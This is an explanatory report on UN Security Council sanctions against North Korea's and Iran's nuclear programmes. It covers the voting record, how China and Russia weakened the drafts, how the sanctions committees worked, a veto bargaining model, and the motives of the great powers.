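# Great-power unity and defection in UN Security Council sanctions on North Korea and Iran

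## How do UN sanctions against a nuclear programme work?

Between 2006 and 2017 the United Nations Security Council adopted eighteen resolutions on the nuclear and missile programmes of North Korea and Iran. Fourteen of them imposed or tightened sanctions, which are bans on trade, finance and travel that every UN member state is legally required to apply. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the fifteen-member Council, and each can veto a resolution. Although they were rivals on many other matters throughout this period, they agreed, at least formally, that neither North Korea nor Iran should have nuclear weapons.

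Can rivals who agree that a third party must not have a technology keep enforcing that agreement? The question matters for the history of arms control and for a newer proposal that leading powers jointly suppress artificial intelligence projects outside their control. Much of the answer depends on procedure, because the UN system gives a single permanent member many chances to stop a sanction besides its veto in the Security Council.

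### The technology in dispute

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons. These states are also the five permanent members of the Council. All other parties to the treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use and can report a state to the Council. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

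That bargain is hard to police because of uranium enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb designers want something near 90%. The gap looks wide, but a plant that has brought uranium to 4% has already done roughly two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, since most of the unwanted material is gone by then. So a country with a fuel plant also has most of what it needs to make bomb material, and an inspector cannot read the owner's intentions off the machines. (The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which a state extracts from used reactor fuel by a process called reprocessing.)

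Iran's government said that enrichment was for peaceful purposes, but other governments suspected a military aim. UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on Iran over uranium enrichment* (2006) reported that the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, could not rule out undeclared nuclear material or activities. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1696* (2006) was the first to demand that Iran stop enriching, and it also recalled the right of treaty members to nuclear energy. North Korea's case was much less ambiguous, because it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and exploded a nuclear device in October 2006.

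### What the Council can order

The Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. It may then call on the parties to take provisional steps (Article 40), order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications (Article 41), or authorise military action (Article 42). With Iran, the Council began with Article 40, demanding in July 2006 that the country suspend enrichment by 31 August. When Iran did not comply, the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41 in December. None of the eighteen resolutions authorised force.

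Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council has no customs service, coastguard or bank regulator, and Article 48 leaves members to carry out those decisions. In practice, a UN sanction is an instruction to some 190 governments, each of which enforces it on its own territory, nationals and ships flying its flag.

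A sanctions resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, with no permanent member voting against it. According to the UN Security Council's *Voting System* page, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if nine other members vote for it. Procedural decisions, such as what goes on the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

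### One measure, from resolution to blacklist

On 22 December 2017, for example, the Council adopted resolution 2397, which limited deliveries of refined petroleum products to North Korea to 500,000 barrels a year from 1 January 2018. Any permanent member could have vetoed the cap or, more usefully, threatened a veto while the number was still under negotiation.

Next, each government has to turn the paragraph into rules that bind its own traders, banks and ports. In the United States the president often does this by executive order. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2022) lists one from April 2011 that put into effect the import limits in resolutions from 2006 and 2009. Pakistan used a statutory order, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *S.R.O. NO 805(i) /2020* (2020), which names ten North Korea resolutions. American and Pakistani law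 matter little for fuel, though, because the cap depends heavily on what officials do in China and Russia, North Korea's only land neighbours apart from South Korea. At this stage a permanent member can weaken the sanctions without a veto by leaving its own ports unwatched, and it can still use its veto if other states ask the Council to act against it.

According to the UN Security Council's summary of the North Korea measures, a navy that suspects a ship of carrying banned cargo may inspect it on the high seas only if the flag state, where the ship is registered, consents. A flag state that refuses must send the ship to a suitable port for the local authorities to search. If it does neither, a committee "shall consider" blacklisting the ship.

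The Council set up the 1718 Committee for North Korea in 2006, in the resolution of that number. Its counterpart for Iran is the 1737 Committee. A sanctions committee asks states what they have done to comply, grants exemptions, acts on reported violations and decides whom to blacklist. The 1718 Committee also adds up fuel deliveries, because the cap of 500,000 barrels covers all suppliers together and no government can tell from its own records whether the limit has been reached. A supplier that does not report its deliveries makes the total too low. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee and decide by consensus, so even an elected member, which has no veto in the Council, can block a decision there. It can do so without a public meeting. The committee's annual report to the UN Security Council for 2018 lists seven informal consultations, with further work done in writing.

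The committee has no investigators of its own. From 2009 it relied on a Panel of Experts, at first seven people and later eight, who traced shipments and payments and reported what they found. The panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The MSMT is a group of eleven countries that took up the panel's work outside the UN. The panel was vulnerable because its mandate lasted only about a year at a time and each renewal required a new Council resolution. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel ceased to exist on 30 April.

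A member can also stop a panel without a veto, by objecting to the people who would serve on it. China and Russia apparently stopped the Iran panel this way in April 2026 by rejecting the UN Secretariat's candidates, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* of Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The two countries say the 1737 Committee on Iran, which lapsed after the 2015 nuclear deal, no longer exists. France, Germany and the United Kingdom say their action in 2025 to restore UN sanctions revived it.

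If a panel does exist and names a shipping company that broke the fuel cap, its report goes to the committee, whose members may or may not agree to blacklist the company. A listing obliges every state to freeze the company's assets. If the target is a ship, ports may have to turn it away and the flag state may have to strike it from its register. Enforcement then depends, again, on whether national authorities are willing to act.

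Even clerical changes to the list need consensus. On 7 March 2024 the North Korea committee amended an entry because the country's Ministry of the People's Armed Forces had become the Ministry of National Defence (United Nations, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2024). Two years later China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update entries on the Iran list. They also objected to the draft of the report that the Iran committee must give the Council every 90 days. The Council's members could not agree on how to share out the 2026 committee chairs, and the North Korea committee still had no chair according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*.

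A majority can overcome such obstruction only on procedural matters. In March 2026 the United States, as that month's Council president, called a briefing on the Iran committee over Chinese and Russian objections. Russia asked for a vote on the agenda, which was adopted with eleven members in favour, two against and two abstaining. The meeting went ahead but did not get the committee working again, because no rule lets nine votes replace a consensus.

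The veto also protects existing sanctions. The resolutions against North Korea have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which Washington, London or Paris could veto. Russia was able to end the panel by vetoing its renewal, but it could not end the fuel cap that way because the cap needs no renewal. The cap still binds all states, including Russia. Sanctions without an end date stay in force after the permanent members stop agreeing on them, but monitoring and enforcement need those members' continued cooperation.

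### The resolutions and the votes

The table lists every resolution in the series. Dates of North Korean tests and launches are local, so some are a day later than in UN records.

| Resolution | Adopted | Trigger | Vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North Korea** | | | |
| 1695 | 15 July 2006 | Missile launches, 5 July 2006 | 15–0–0 |
| 1718 | 14 October 2006 | First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 15–0–0 |
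| 1874 | 12 June 2009 | Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 15–0–0 |
| 2087 | 22 January 2013 | Rocket launch, 12 December 2012 | 15–0–0 |
| 2094 | 7 March 2013 | Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 15–0–0 |
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016, and a rocket launch in February | 15–0–0 |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 15–0–0 |
| 2356 | 2 June 2017 | Series of missile launches | 15–0–0 |
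| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | Two intercontinental missile launches, July 2017 | 15–0–0 |
| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 15–0–0 |
| 2397 | 22 December 2017 | Intercontinental missile launch, 29 November 2017 | 15–0–0 |
| **Iran** | | | |
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | IAEA unable to give assurances about undeclared activity | 14–1–0 (Qatar against) |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | Iran did not suspend enrichment | 15–0–0 |
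| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | Enrichment continued | 15–0–0 |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | Enrichment continued; dispute over IAEA access to design information | 14–0–1 (Indonesia abstaining) |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | Enrichment continued; no new sanctions | 15–0–0 |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | Continued non-compliance | 12–2–1 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) |
| 2231 | 20 July 2015 | Nuclear deal of 14 July 2015 | 15–0–0 |

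The UN's library catalogue gives the wrong trigger for two resolutions in the table. Its title for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2094 (2013)* (2013) refers to a missile launch, but the trigger was North Korea's third nuclear test, as Davenport reported at the time in *UN Imposes New Sanctions on N. Korea*. Its title for the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 2397 (2017)* (2017) refers to a nuclear test, but the trigger was a missile launch.

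No permanent member voted against or abstained on any of the eighteen resolutions. The dissent came from five elected members and all of it concerned Iran, probably because the case against Iran was easier to dispute. North Korea prompted each round of sanctions with an explosion or a launch that other countries could detect, whereas the case against Iran rested on what it had failed to do and what inspectors could not confirm. In 2010, Brazil and Turkey had also negotiated a rival plan for Iran to send some of its uranium to Turkey in return for fuel for a medical research reactor in Tehran. Brazil's ambassador complained that the plan had not had enough time to work, according to VOA's *UN Security Council Adopts Tough New Round of Iran Sanctions*, but China and Russia still voted for the new sanctions.

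These five governments cast all ninety of their votes in favour, but that record overstates how far they agreed. Diplomats seldom bring a draft to a vote when they expect a veto, so the table contains only texts that all five were already willing to accept. China and Russia had weakened many of them before agreeing to them.

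## What did China and Russia remove from the draft resolutions?

China and Russia did most of their cutting in private. The United States drafted the North Korea resolutions and normally settled the wording with China before showing it to anyone else, so many of them have no public early draft to compare with the result. The elected members learned that resolution 2356 was coming only two days before the vote in June 2017, and received the text one day before, according to Security Council Report's *Adoption of Resolution on the DPRK with New Sanctions Designations* (2017). (DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.)

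### The oil embargo of September 2017

The changes to Resolution 2375 are much better documented. Three days after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, the United States sent a draft to all fifteen Council members while it still had large differences with China. The Council adopted a weaker text five days later. The table compares the American draft, *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017), with the adopted text. It draws on side-by-side extracts from the campaign site Human Rights Voices and on Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017).

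| Subject | US draft, 6 September 2017 | Resolution 2375, 11 September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil sales to North Korea | Total ban | Each supplier may sell as much as in the previous twelve months |
| Refined oil products | Total ban | 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017, then 2 million a year |
| Natural gas liquids and condensates (light oils) | Total ban | Total ban |
| North Korean textile exports | Ban | Ban |
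| Suspect ships on the high seas | Any state may inspect listed ships, using "all necessary measures" | Inspection only with the flag state's consent |
| Assets abroad | Freeze on all funds of Kim Jong Un, the ruling party and the government | No such freeze |
| New names on the blacklist | Five officials, including Kim, and six organisations | One official and three organisations |
| North Korean workers abroad | No work permits without the sanctions committee's approval; expulsion of workers who send money to their government | The same rule for new permits, but workers with existing contracts may stay; no expulsion clause |
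| Foreign coal passing through the North Korean port of Rajin | End of an existing exemption | Exemption stays |

China supplied most of North Korea's crude oil, and the resolution capped those sales at their existing level. It did cut imports of refined products such as diesel. North Korea imported 4.5 million barrels of these in 2016, according to the American figure in Inquirer's *UN Security Council imposes new sanctions on North Korea*, so the cap of 2 million a year allowed less than half that amount. The interim limit ran at the same yearly rate (Thompson Hine, 2017). An American official told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the outcome was the result of negotiation.

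The clause on ships contained the phrase "all necessary measures", which the Council usually uses to authorise force. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the United States had nine particular ships in mind. Several members besides China and Russia disliked the idea of boarding a ship without its flag state's consent. According to Energy Voice, the organisations removed from the blacklist included the army and the national airline.

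Counting deletions probably overstates what the United States gave up. China had resisted an oil embargo before, so the Americans may well have put one in the draft expecting to trade it away. The proposed freeze on government assets was also less new than it looks. Since March 2016, states had been required to freeze North Korean government and ruling-party funds linked to the weapons programmes or other banned activity, and the September draft would have removed the need to show that link. Still, the embargo was more than a bargaining chip, and The Soufan Center's *The United Nations Acts Against North Korea* (2017) judged that China and Russia would have vetoed it.

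### Cargo, coal and workers

Drafts can also understate what the threat of a veto keeps out of a resolution, because diplomats leave out measures they expect to lose. Leopold's *UN Weighs Sanctions against N. Korea* (2006) reported that after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the United States wanted inspections of all cargo entering or leaving the country. But the draft of 10 October contained no power to stop ships at sea. RSIS (2006), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought this was probably because Washington knew China would refuse.

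The American draft shrank within days. By 12 October the Americans had softened the language on cargo and omitted a Japanese proposal to bar North Korean ships and aircraft from foreign ports and airports, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. They also gave up a freeze on the proceeds of counterfeiting, money-laundering and drugs. The revised text still included a total arms embargo among its main points, according to Dawn's *US draft* (2006). Two days later, resolution 1718 limited the embargo to major hardware such as tanks, warships, combat aircraft and missiles. China had secured an exemption for light weapons, according to the American China specialist Joel Wuthnow in *A View from the United States on Sino-U.S. Relations* (2017).

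Resolution 1718 only "calls upon" states to cooperate in cargo inspections under their own laws and existing international law. The lawyers Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, concluded that this could hardly justify boarding a foreign ship without consent, which the United States had sought. Right after voting for the resolution, China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, told reporters that the inspection clause was still unacceptable and that China would not carry out inspections. He also praised the text as "watered-down", according to The Washington Times (2006).

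China and Russia wanted above all to rule out force. In July 2006, after North Korea launched missiles, China said it would veto any resolution under Chapter VII, and Japan's proposal to invoke it failed, as JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts compromise resolution putting sanctions on North Korea* (2006) reported. After the nuclear test in October, China accepted Chapter VII on condition that the resolution cite Article 41, which covers only measures short of force, as Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2006) explained. The citation was meant to stop any government from later presenting the resolution as permission to attack, an argument that had divided the Council over Iraq in 2003, and it removed no sanctions from the draft.

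Dawn reported that Russia also asked for time limits on the sanctions and did not get them. This may have been the most important request the Western members refused in 2006. If the North Korea sanctions had had an expiry date, Russia could have ended them as easily as it ended the Panel of Experts.

Glaser, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy, wrote in January 2016 that China had until then kept all economic sanctions out of the UN resolutions. Two months later, Resolution 2270 banned North Korean exports of coal and iron, but at China's insistence it allowed sales "exclusively for livelihood purposes", meaning trade that supported ordinary people and did not pay for weapons. The resolution took seven weeks to negotiate, compared with less than four after the previous nuclear test, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2016).

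Money from coal can be spent on anything, so nobody outside North Korea could check what a given shipment paid for. Analysts told the Lincoln Daily News at the time that the exemption would be impossible to monitor. The Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal* took the sanctions' failure as its starting point. Resolution 2321, of November 2016, replaced the test of purpose with a cap on North Korea's coal exports of 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower, a cut Wuthnow puts at about 60%. The cap still allowed a large trade, but customs figures could show whether China had exceeded it. Resolution 2371 banned the exports completely in August 2017.

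Russia usually entered the bargaining late, when the United States and China had a text and wanted a quick vote. It delayed the vote on resolution 2270 by invoking a 24-hour review, and its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Americans had met some of its concerns, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *U.N. delays vote on tough new North Korea sanctions at Russia’s request*. Russia won a larger concession in resolution 2397 in December 2017, which ordered all states to send North Korean workers home. Russia had many of these workers. Its deputy ambassador, Vladimir Safronkov, told the Council that the deadline was extended from 12 months to 24 "at the very last moment", according to the Russian state agency TASS. He added that the sanctions did not affect North Korea's airline or a joint railway project between Russia and Rajin.

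The extra year could have brought North Korea several hundred million dollars, depending on how many workers' contracts ran out in the meantime. About 93,000 North Koreans worked abroad, by an American estimate, and the US mission had said that September's ban on new work permits would eventually cost the country about $500 million a year (both figures from Lederer (2017), *UN imposes tough new sanctions on North Korea*).

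Resolution 2397 also cut the annual cap on refined products from 2 million barrels to 500,000, almost 90% below the 2016 figure. It allowed 4 million barrels of crude, which the American Society of International Law described as the current level. For a second time, the Council tightened limits on diesel and petrol but left the supply of crude roughly unchanged. The American demands for a full oil embargo and a freeze on the leader's assets failed again.

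### Iran: a reactor, a bank and a missile contract

Russia was building a nuclear power station at Bushehr, so it had a commercial stake in the first sanctions on Iran. A European draft of October 2006 exempted the construction work but not the fuel. Resolution 1737, which the Council adopted in December, exempted both. It allowed sales of equipment for light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr, and of low-enriched uranium already built into fuel assemblies for them. The resolution also replaced a mandatory travel ban on people in the nuclear and missile programmes with a call for "vigilance", and required governments only to tell the sanctions committee when such a person arrived. The Council made the ban compulsory for some people on the sanctions list in 2008 and for everyone on it in 2010.

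By 2010 the United States and its European allies wanted measures against Iran's energy sector and central bank. Resolution 1929 mentions both only in its non-binding preamble, which notes a potential connection between energy revenue and the nuclear programme and recalls the need for vigilance over dealings with Iranian banks, including the central bank. Russia's Foreign Ministry said on the day of the vote that negotiators had kept out language leading to "crippling" or "paralyzing" sanctions, according to Iran Watch's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson Remarks on United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2010). The ministry also pointed to the reference to Article 41 and to a separate sentence stating that nothing in the resolution compelled the use of force.

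Russia also received benefits outside the text. On 18 May 2010 the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, announced that the permanent members had agreed on a draft. Three days later the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed on Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, over dealings with Iran. That same month President Obama sent a stalled agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with Russia back to Congress. The timing suggests a trade but does not prove one, because Washington was trying to improve relations with Moscow generally and had signed a nuclear arms treaty with it in April.

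In 2007, Russia had agreed to sell Iran the S-300, a long-range air defence system that could have protected nuclear sites from air attack. Resolution 1929 banned sales of several kinds of heavy weapon to Iran, including missiles, but it took its definitions from a UN arms register whose missile category leaves out most surface-to-air systems. Christopher Ford, who had worked on non-proliferation in the previous American administration, thought the gap all too convenient for Moscow (*A Conveniently Partial Iranian Arms Embargo*, 2010).

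Russian officials contradicted one another about what the text meant. The day after the vote, the Foreign Ministry said that the resolution did not cover the S-300, Ynet's *Russia* reported. One day later, an unnamed Kremlin official said that it did. An American spokesman told The Moscow Times that the resolution did not specifically prohibit the sale but called for "vigilance and restraint" over all other arms. By late June Russia had decided to cancel the sale, and its deputy foreign minister cited the resolution, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *S-300 Cancelled* (2010) casts doubt on whether the text required it.

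The vagueness let Russia withhold the missiles, get credit for doing so in Washington and still deliver them later without breaking the resolution. A clear ban would have ended the contract for good, while a clear exemption would have put pressure on Moscow to honour it.

### How a veto sets the limit

A simple model explains why the United States got so much more of what it wanted in some months than in others. The model places sanctions on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (everything in the American draft of September 2017). Each government has an ideal point on the scale and dislikes a text more the further the text is from that point, in either direction. As an example, the American ideal could be 10 and the Chinese ideal 2, with no sanctions yet in place.

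If China vetoes a draft, sanctions stay at 0, two points below its ideal of 2. A text at 4 is two points above that ideal, so China will accept anything up to 4 but veto a 5. A drafter can push a reluctant member well past its preference, because that member has to compare the draft with what happens if the draft fails.

In general, the strongest text a reluctant member will accept is p + |q − p| + c. Here p is the level of sanctions the member prefers, q is the level already in force, and |q − p| is the distance between them. The last term, c, is the extra harm the member expects if the Council fails to act, such as an American military strike or penalties on its banks. The numbers below are only illustrations.

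| Situation | Sanctions in force (q) | China's ideal (p) | Cost of failure (c) | Strongest text China accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resolution | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No new provocation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 (nothing new passes) |
| New nuclear test | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Threat of unilateral action, no test | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nuclear test and threat | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

In the spring of 2017, North Korea launched a series of ballistic missiles, and the United States reportedly proposed limits on crude oil and on workers' earnings. Security Council Report wrote at the time that diplomats widely understood China would not accept new measures without a nuclear test or an intercontinental launch. Resolution 2356 therefore imposed no new kind of sanction and added 14 people and four organisations to the blacklist, fewer than the United States had first proposed. North Korea then launched two intercontinental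 missiles in July and tested a nuclear weapon in September. By the end of September, the Council had banned North Korea's coal and textile exports and stopped most of the growth in permits for its workers abroad.

Wuthnow's book also concludes that the shock of the nuclear tests best explains China's votes on North Korea in 2006 and 2009 (quoted in Sava 2017, *Book Review of Chinese Diplomacy and the UN Security Council*). After the 2009 test, Jeffrey Bader, who handled Asia policy in the Obama White House, and a colleague warned Chinese officials that a weak response would make Americans consider pre-emption more seriously. Bader considered this argument useful in winning China's vote for resolution 1874. He has some reason to credit his own argument, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) also thought that China needed to dissuade Washington from extreme responses that would hurt Chinese interests.

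Financial threats worked in a similar way. In 2005 the US Treasury proposed penalties against a small bank in Macau that it suspected of laundering North Korean money, and larger Chinese banks stopped dealing with North Korea for fear of losing access to the American market. Wuthnow describes the Treasury's 2016 sanctions on a trading company in the Chinese border city of Dandong as part of the American effort to win China's support for harsher UN measures. That pressure coincided with two nuclear tests, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure and the tests each contributed to China's support.

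A side payment affects a member's decision in the same way as a threat, because the member loses the payment if it votes no. This explanation fits the Iranian case, where there was no nuclear test to change members' minds. Wuthnow concludes that winning China's vote in 2010 took a concerted effort by the United States and its allies, together with concessions. Jung (2015), in *China’s Strategic Choices towards North Korea and Iran*, tested the stronger claim that China cooperates only for material rewards, and found that neither an alliance against American power nor genuine adoption of the non-proliferation norm explained China's conduct.

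When China and Russia are both reluctant, the text has to satisfy the more reluctant of the two. If China would accept stricter sanctions than Russia, the other members have to weaken the text to what Russia will accept or give Russia something in return for accepting more. The longer deadline for workers was roughly such a concession. Wishnick (2019), in *The Sino-Russian Partnership and the North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, also notes that Russia used the threat of a veto to dilute sanctions on North Korea.

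The model's main weakness is that it puts all measures on a single scale. China accepted a ban on luxury goods but refused permission to use force, which it treated as different in kind. The model also assumes that governments carry out the resolutions they vote for.

### Empty texts or the price of agreement?

Critics argue that the cuts defeated the resolutions' purpose. The Daily Signal's *China, Russia Again Block UN Action on North Korea* accuses the two countries of acting as North Korea's lawyer in the Council, but concedes that they accepted stronger resolutions after the worst violations. The opposite reading is that only a weaker text could have bound China at all. In 38 North's *UN Security Council’s New Sanctions on the DPRK* (2016), Richard Nephew, who had worked on sanctions for the American government, called resolution 2270 a substantial escalation, provided that states implemented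 it properly.

Many of the measures that China and Russia weakened did come back in a stronger form.

| Measure on North Korea | Weaker version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo inspection | 2006: a request to cooperate; 2013: a duty where a state suspects banned goods | March 2016: a duty to inspect all cargo |
| Sales of small arms to North Korea | 2006: outside the embargo | March 2016: inside the embargo |
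| Coal exports | March 2016: open to "livelihood" sales | November 2016: a cap; August 2017: a ban |
| Imports of refined oil products | September 2017: 2 million barrels a year | December 2017: 500,000 barrels a year |
| Workers abroad | August 2017: no increase; September 2017: no new permits | December 2017: all to go home within 24 months |

This record suggests that the resolutions still had substance after they were diluted, but the delays did harm. The United States asked for inspection of all cargo in October 2006 and got it nearly ten years later, after three more nuclear tests. Coal went from a loose exemption to a ban in 17 months, and the fuel cap fell by three-quarters in just over three months. The Council moved faster as North Korea's weapons improved, so the toughest measures arrived when there was least left to prevent. The Council never adopted the full oil embargo, the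 freeze on Kim's assets or the right to board ships by force.

Instead of accepting weaker texts, the United States could have insisted on its drafts, taken the veto and imposed the same measures with its allies. Those measures would not have bound China or its traders. According to Wuthnow, China bought 89% of North Korea's exports and supplied 87% of its imports in 2014, excluding a joint industrial zone with South Korea. Because China's share was so large, even an obligation on China that let some trade through could have more effect than a complete embargo by everyone else. The argument is weaker for Iran, which sold its oil to many countries. The United States and the European Union later imposed the energy and banking measures on Iran themselves.

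The case for diluting the drafts therefore depends on China and Russia enforcing what was left. Under the model, there is reason to doubt this, because the strictest text a member will accept is stricter than the one it wants. A government that wanted a strictness of 5 but voted for 8 can enforce only 5 at its own ports, where other members have no say.

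## Why did China and Russia vote for sanctions and then limit them?

The veto model takes each government's preferred level of sanctions as given, but whether China enforces the sanctions it voted for depends on why it wanted them. A government that wants sanctions to stop a country from building a nuclear weapon will enforce them differently at its ports from one that wants them to prevent an American air strike. Scholars and diplomats have offered four main explanations, which overlap but predict different behavior.

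| What the power wants | When it should support sanctions | Where it should draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a troublesome neighbour standing | After a test that angers it | At anything that might topple the government, above all an oil cut-off |
| To forestall a war or harsher unilateral penalties | When it believes Washington's threats | At the least that will satisfy Washington; support should fade with the threats |
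| To protect its trade | When it has little business to lose, or someone offers a replacement | At its own firms' contracts |
| To bring the target to talks without forcing a change of regime | When the target refuses to negotiate | At punishment for its own sake; relief should follow concessions |

### A bomb next door, or a collapse

North Korea's bomb is a practical problem for China because each test gives the United States grounds to put more weapons in the region. After voting for resolution 2375 in September 2017, China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, called for the removal of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, from South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). He also hoped that Washington would not try to change the North Korean regime, cause its collapse, hurry reunification or send troops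 north of the 38th parallel, near the border between the Koreas. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the drafters had been reluctant to reaffirm these "four nos".

Any of the four could remove China's buffer against American forces. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Hearing on China's Relations with North Korea* adds that a large influx of refugees could stir up unrest among the more than one million ethnic Koreans in China's north-east. The Christian Science Monitor's *5 reasons why China won't help the US on North Korea* reports that tens of thousands of North Koreans fled to China during the 1990s famine, and that a war or crisis might send hundreds of thousands. The China analyst Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 that Beijing would prefer North Korea to disarm but could "more easily stomach" a nuclear ally than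 war or collapse.

That ranking fits China's conduct in 2013. It voted for tougher sanctions in March, after the third nuclear test. In July Kleine-Ahlbrandt quoted an analyst who called denuclearisation a long-term goal that "cannot come at the price of stability".

China's fear of a North Korean collapse makes its support for the 2017 sanctions harder to explain. After the September vote, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said the Council had now banned 90% of North Korea's exports. Anger was part of the reason China agreed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving North Korea Strategy* (2019) describes fractious relations between Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un before early 2018, and a debate inside China over North Korea's strategic value. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *China's Evolving North Korea Strategy* (2017) suggests that Beijing may also have wanted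 to signal its discontent.

Fear of war probably explains the rest. Haley warned that if North Korea did not stop, "we will act to stop it ourselves". The next day, China promised in its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Remarks* (2017) that it would "by no means allow the Peninsula to descend into war and chaos".

Refusing sanctions raised the risk of an American strike, but accepting all of them raised the risk of North Korea's collapse. China therefore accepted bans on most of North Korea's exports but kept supplying it with crude oil. The Cato Institute's *Will China Solve North Korea Problem* concludes that Beijing tightened enforcement "no more than the DPRK can bear".

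Chinese analysts also argue that hard pressure backfires. *The Iran Nuclear Issue* (2010), an International Crisis Group briefing, cites their example that China halted oil deliveries to North Korea in September 2006 and the North conducted its first nuclear test within days. The sequence proves little, since no country prepares a nuclear test in days, but it may well have made Chinese officials wary of cutting off oil again.

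### Russia's vote on Iran in 2010

Iran has no land border with Russia or China, so fear of refugees cannot explain why both also limited the sanctions on Iran. Trade is also a weak explanation for Russia's position, because Russia traded little with Iran. The arms-control analyst Pikayev (2010), in *Why Russia Supported Sanctions Against Iran*, put that trade at little more than $3 billion in 2009, about a tenth of Russia's 2008 trade with Turkey. The Bushehr reactor had helped Russia's nuclear industry survive the 1990s, but by 2010 it was one contract among many. Russia therefore had little trade to lose by voting yes, especially as the resolutions exempted Bushehr.

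Russia also had its own reasons to worry about an Iranian bomb. In the 1990s some analysts had argued that Russia could tolerate one, since the two countries were on good terms and Russia's arsenal would deter an attack. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 caused little alarm in Moscow, but Pakistan responded with its own tests, which worried Moscow much more because Pakistan had close ties to the Taliban. According to Pikayev, the episode showed that a friendly country's bomb can prompt an unfriendly country to get one.

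Concern about proliferation seems to have given Russia a reason to want some sanctions, while its relations with the United States largely decided when it would vote for them. Iran went on enriching uranium, yet Russia blocked any new sanctions from the autumn of 2008 because it was angry at the American reaction to its war with Georgia. It stopped blocking them once relations with Washington improved.

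Moscow may also have hoped that a UN resolution would substitute for unilateral US sanctions. But on the day of the vote, Russia objected in the Foreign Ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson Remarks* (2010) that some partners were already planning stricter sanctions of their own. It called this an attempt to place oneself "above" the Security Council and threatened to retaliate if such measures hit Russian companies. Congress soon passed penalties for foreign firms that sold petrol to Iran. Pikayev notes that Americans had welcomed the UN resolution partly because it might lead to tougher measures. A vote meant to prevent unilateral sanctions can therefore help justify them, and a reluctant power that has seen this happen has reason to demand more concessions before its next vote.

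### China, Iranian oil and Gulf oil

China had more to lose because Iran supplied 11.4% of its imported crude oil in early 2010, according to *The Iran Nuclear Issue*, and Western sanctions had removed most of the competition for Chinese firms in Iran. Chinese analysts also saw no urgency. One told the Crisis Group that China did not want a nuclear-armed Iran but did not "feel there is a need to take action now".

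Delay therefore suited China. In *China's Iran Policies*, the political scientist Garver (2011) counted 26 months between the IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its obligations and the agency's report to the Security Council, though he did not blame China alone for that gap. He estimated that China's delaying tactics as a whole probably gained Iran several years.

The United States tried to reduce Iran's leverage over China by helping China find other oil suppliers. In August 2009 American officials told the Saudi oil minister that selling more Saudi crude to China would weaken that leverage, according to leaked cables described in the Taipei Times (2011). A French diplomat said the Saudis had told the Chinese, "If you want oil from us ... then you must put more pressure on Iran." The United Arab Emirates agreed to raise its sales to China from 50,000 barrels a day to at least 150,000. By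 2010 Iran's share of China's crude imports had fallen to 8.9%, according to Garver's figures, and Beijing had told its oil companies to proceed slowly with their Iranian projects.

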